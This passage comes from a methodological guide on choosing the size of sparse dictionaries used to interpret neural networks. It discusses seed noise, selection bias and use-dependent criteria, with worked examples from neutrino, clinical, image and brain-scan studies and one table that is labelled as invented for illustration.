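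The model's loss after substitution reflects only the reconstruction errors that affect its output. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network that estimates a neutrino's direction from light pulses in the IceCube detector. Replacing the network's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions changed the estimated direction by 0.65° on average, while replacing them with their average changed it by 56°.

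But removing the atoms for physical concepts, such as the brightness of an event, also left the direction almost unchanged. A dictionary without those atoms could have done nearly as well on the substitution test.

### When a gain is larger than the noise

If each dictionary size is trained with n seeds and the standard deviation between seeds is σ, the difference between two sizes' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With three seeds this is 0.82σ, so a reasonable rule is to ignore gains below twice that, or about 1.6σ. Each size should be compared with the best larger size as well as the next one up, because several gains below this threshold can add up to one above it.

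Reconstruction error often varies too little between seeds for noise to determine when the search stops. Across four seeds, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' dictionaries explained 99.37% of the variance, give or take 0.01 percentage points, so almost any increase in K would produce a gain larger than the noise. The search therefore has to stop when the gain falls below the minimum worthwhile gain from step 1.

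Among sizes that perform equally well, the smallest leaves fewer atoms to describe and check, and gives each atom more training examples on average.

### One sweep, four answers

The figures below are invented to show how different measures can favor different values of K. "Recurring atoms" are those that reappear when the dictionary is retrained with another seed. The second-to-last row gives the smallest difference that counts, and the last row gives the smallest K that no larger K improves on by more than that difference.

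| Dictionary size K | FVU at s = 32 | Active atoms needed for 20% FVU | Single-atom probe accuracy | Recurring atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 24.0% | 48 | 81% | 930 |
| 2,048 | 20.0% | 32 | 85% | 1,740 |
| 4,096 | 17.5% | 24 | 86% | 2,910 |
| 8,192 | 15.8% | 21 | 84% | 2,950 |
| 16,384 | 14.6% | 20 | 80% | 2,940 |
| Smallest difference that counts | 0.5 points | 2 | 2 points | 100 |
| K selected | 16,384 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

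Error is lowest at the largest size in the grid, which shows only that it was still falling when the sweep ended. The percentage of recurring atoms falls from 91% to 18% as the dictionary grows, so using it instead of the number of recurring atoms would favour 1,024 and add a fifth disagreement.

The choice between these answers depends on the intended use. If more than one measure matters for that use, the researcher can choose by one and set a minimum standard for the others. For example, someone who wants accurate probes but also needs an FVU below 18% would choose 4,096 atoms, because the FVU with 2,048 is too high.

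### Intensive-care records

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sweep in which the measures do disagree. The paper decomposes the activations of networks that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records. Each atom combines a few clinical variables with up to four time windows, and each patient's code uses 128 windows at every dictionary size.

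The table shows their results for predicting patient deaths in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Faithfulness measures how much the prediction changes when they replace the measurements that the explanation ranks highest. Plausibility is the AUC (here called AUROC) for ranking measurements that indicate organ failure above those that don't.

| Dictionary size K | Unused atoms | Atoms active in over 1% of patient episodes | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
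|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.3% | 281 | .137 | .711 |
| 640 | 0.0% | 417 | .165 | .734 |
| 1,280 | 2.0% | 469 | .149 | .756 |
| 2,560 | 23.5% | 524 | .143 | .700 |

Plausibility favours 1,280 atoms and faithfulness favours 640. Yeo and colleagues chose 1,280 as a compromise between these two measures and the share of atoms in use.

Seed noise weakens the case for 1,280 atoms. In a separate experiment, three seeds of the same design at that size had an average plausibility of .739 (standard deviation .013) and an average faithfulness of .140 (standard deviation .006). With those averages, the larger dictionary's lead in plausibility over the 640-atom one shrinks from .022 to .005, well under one standard deviation. Faithfulness at 640 atoms is about four standard deviations above the average for 1,280.

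The procedure would therefore give 640 concepts for now, since no larger size is clearly better and 320 has noticeably lower faithfulness. The next step would be to train the 640-concept dictionary with more seeds, because its figures have no measure of spread.

The noise may also be larger than the standard deviation between the three seeds. With K fixed at 1,280, plausibility was .756 with 128 windows per patient, .714 with 256 and .763 with 512. The dip at 256 is about three times that standard deviation, although Yeo and colleagues describe the results as a steady rise with the number of windows.

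The sweep also doesn't include reconstruction error or seed agreement at each size, so it can't show whether the extra atoms in the larger dictionaries would recur in another run.

A researcher should also try reviving dead atoms before concluding that K is too large. In the 1,280-atom dictionary, 80% of the atoms went unused without the loss term that revives them, but only 2% did when it was included. The same remedy eliminated 286 dead atoms in the 1,024-atom neutrino dictionary.

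### Networks that store images

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) examines networks that store an image as a function from pixel coordinates to colours. The study trains dictionaries of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 atoms at five levels of sparsity, for two network designs with 256-dimensional activations.

Reconstruction quality levels off well before 4,096 atoms. In one design, doubling K beyond 2,048 improves the image that the network produces from the reconstructed activations by less than 0.5 decibels on average. The other design fitted its images too poorly in the sweep for this test to be informative. The study nevertheless chooses 4,096 atoms with s = 32, mainly because atoms in larger dictionaries are active at a smaller share of the pixels, which it interprets as the atoms becoming more localised.

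This measure can't determine K, because the average firing rate is s/K whatever the image contains. With s = 32, the average atom is active at 1.6% of pixels when K is 2,048, 0.8% when it is 4,096 and 0.4% when it is 8,192. Atoms active at random pixels would show the same decline, and the rule would always select the largest dictionary.

A better measure of locality would be how much closer together an atom's active pixels are than the same number of randomly chosen pixels. If that measure didn't improve beyond 2,048 atoms, the procedure would stop there.

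The final dictionary needs its own checks because the sweep can be a poor guide to how many atoms it will use. At the chosen setting, at least 85% of atoms were in use at every layer of the networks in the sweep. In the main experiments, however, between 59% and 74% of atoms were dead in the deepest layers of one design, leaving roughly 1,100 to 1,700 working atoms out of 4,096.

### Brain scans

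In *Med-SegLens* (2026), Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli studied networks that outline tumours in brain scans. Using scans from adult patients, they compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many atoms as activation dimensions. They chose the middle size because the smallest dictionary had higher error and broader atoms, while the largest split concepts further and had many more dead atoms.

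Reconstruction error and the number of dead atoms support this choice, but the judgement that the middle dictionary is more interpretable is reported without a score for each size. Sparse probes for labels such as swelling or dead tissue would have provided one, because the scans already have those regions marked.

Seed agreement matters even more here because Ahmed and colleagues also compare dictionaries from different groups of patients. They find that the adult and child dictionaries share 58.9% of their atoms, while the adult and sub-Saharan African dictionaries share 43.2%. They attribute the lower figure to differences in scanners and image quality.

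Changing the seed alone can lower the shared fraction, so the comparison between patient groups needs a baseline at the same K, from two dictionaries trained on the same patients with different seeds. The African group also has only 60 scans, compared with 1,251 for the adult group, so a K that suits the adult data could be too large for the African data.

### Tuning K on the labels in the results

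Choosing K by its score on a set of labels and then reporting that score makes the dictionary look better than it is. Suppose four sizes are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of .013, as plausibility did on MIMIC-III. The best of the four scores will exceed the true average by about .013. With 20 combinations of K and s, the expected excess rises to .024.

The MIMIC-III results fit this pattern. Yeo and colleagues used the plausibility of .756 to help select 1,280 atoms, and they also report it as their main result for this network and task. The average over three seeds is .017 lower.

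Yeo and colleagues tested their chosen dictionary on patients from a later database, MIMIC-IV, without retraining it, and plausibility was again .756. This is good evidence that the dictionary works on new patients. It doesn't show that 1,280 is a better size than 640, because a dictionary that turned out well by chance will keep its advantage on new data. Comparing the sizes would require training dictionaries at both sizes with new seeds.

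A good score for one task may not carry over to others either. Yeo and colleagues used the same K for three prediction tasks on both databases, with separate dictionaries for each. For the type of network they used in the sweep, plausibility averaged .593 over the six combinations of task and database. The highest score, .756, was for the combination they used to compare dictionary sizes. The lowest, .312, was for predicting long hospital stays in MIMIC-IV and is worse than random ranking. The tasks differ in other ways, so tuning K may not explain the gap, but .756 is clearly not typical.

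Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues avoided using concept labels to choose K. They compared dictionaries with 2, 4 and 8 times as many atoms as the 256 activation dimensions, and chose 1,024 atoms with s = 16. The choice depended on reconstruction, the effect on the estimated direction, and how the dictionary used its atoms. They divided a million events into five separate sets:

- 75% for training the dictionaries
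- 10% for choosing K and the other settings
- 7% for finding atoms that seem to match a physical concept
- 6% for testing those matches
- 2% for testing what happens when they change the atoms

Choosing K without concept labels supports a stronger claim than a new test set alone would. If the researchers had chosen K to match brightness labels, an atom for brightness would be weaker evidence that the dictionary finds physical concepts without supervision. Testing on new events would correct for a score that was high by chance, but K would still have been tuned to brightness.

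Someone who needs labels to choose K can hold out whole concepts as well as examples. With Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, for instance, one could choose K on 80 and report results on the other 33. Closely related tasks should stay on the same side of the split, since a K that suits one news topic will probably suit another.

Leakage can occur even without labels. The study of image-storing networks uses the share of active pixels to choose K and then reports that the atoms of one network design are localised, a result that the choice of K may have favoured. The comparison between the two designs is more reliable than the description of either one, because both use the same K.

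### How the answer depends on the use

For probing, K is a setting of the classifier, so it is legitimate to tune it on the target label. The researcher chooses K and the number of atoms per probe on validation examples, then reports accuracy on separate test examples. The researcher should also compare the results with those of an ordinary probe on the activations. If that probe does as well, it may be best not to use a dictionary. In the invented sweep, a researcher interested in probing would choose 2,048 atoms.

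For listing a model's concepts, the number of recurring atoms is a better guide, and it would mean choosing 4,096 in the same sweep. The researcher also has to decide how rare a listed concept can be. Yeo and colleagues generate descriptions only for atoms active in more than 1% of patient episodes. By that standard, enlarging the dictionary from 640 to 2,560 atoms adds only 107 to the list. Sparse probes are still useful for finding gaps, since a recurring atom can miss some of the cases its description covers.

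A researcher looking for unknown concepts needs a larger K, because the interesting ones may be rare. A concept that appears on one token in 100,000 needs a dictionary with about 100,000 working atoms, by Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb. Probes can't measure success directly without labels for the unknown concepts, but known rare concepts can stand in for them. The researcher can set aside labels for a few dozen known rare concepts, count how many have a matching atom at each K, and stop increasing K when the count no longer rises.

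A larger dictionary also produces more false discoveries. If a test wrongly accepts one meaningless atom in 1,000, about 16 atoms in a dictionary of 16,384 will pass by chance. Repeating the test on independent data would probably eliminate all of them, which is why Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues find candidate atoms in one set of events and test them in another. For this use, an atom that appears with only one seed can remain a candidate until it fails such a test.
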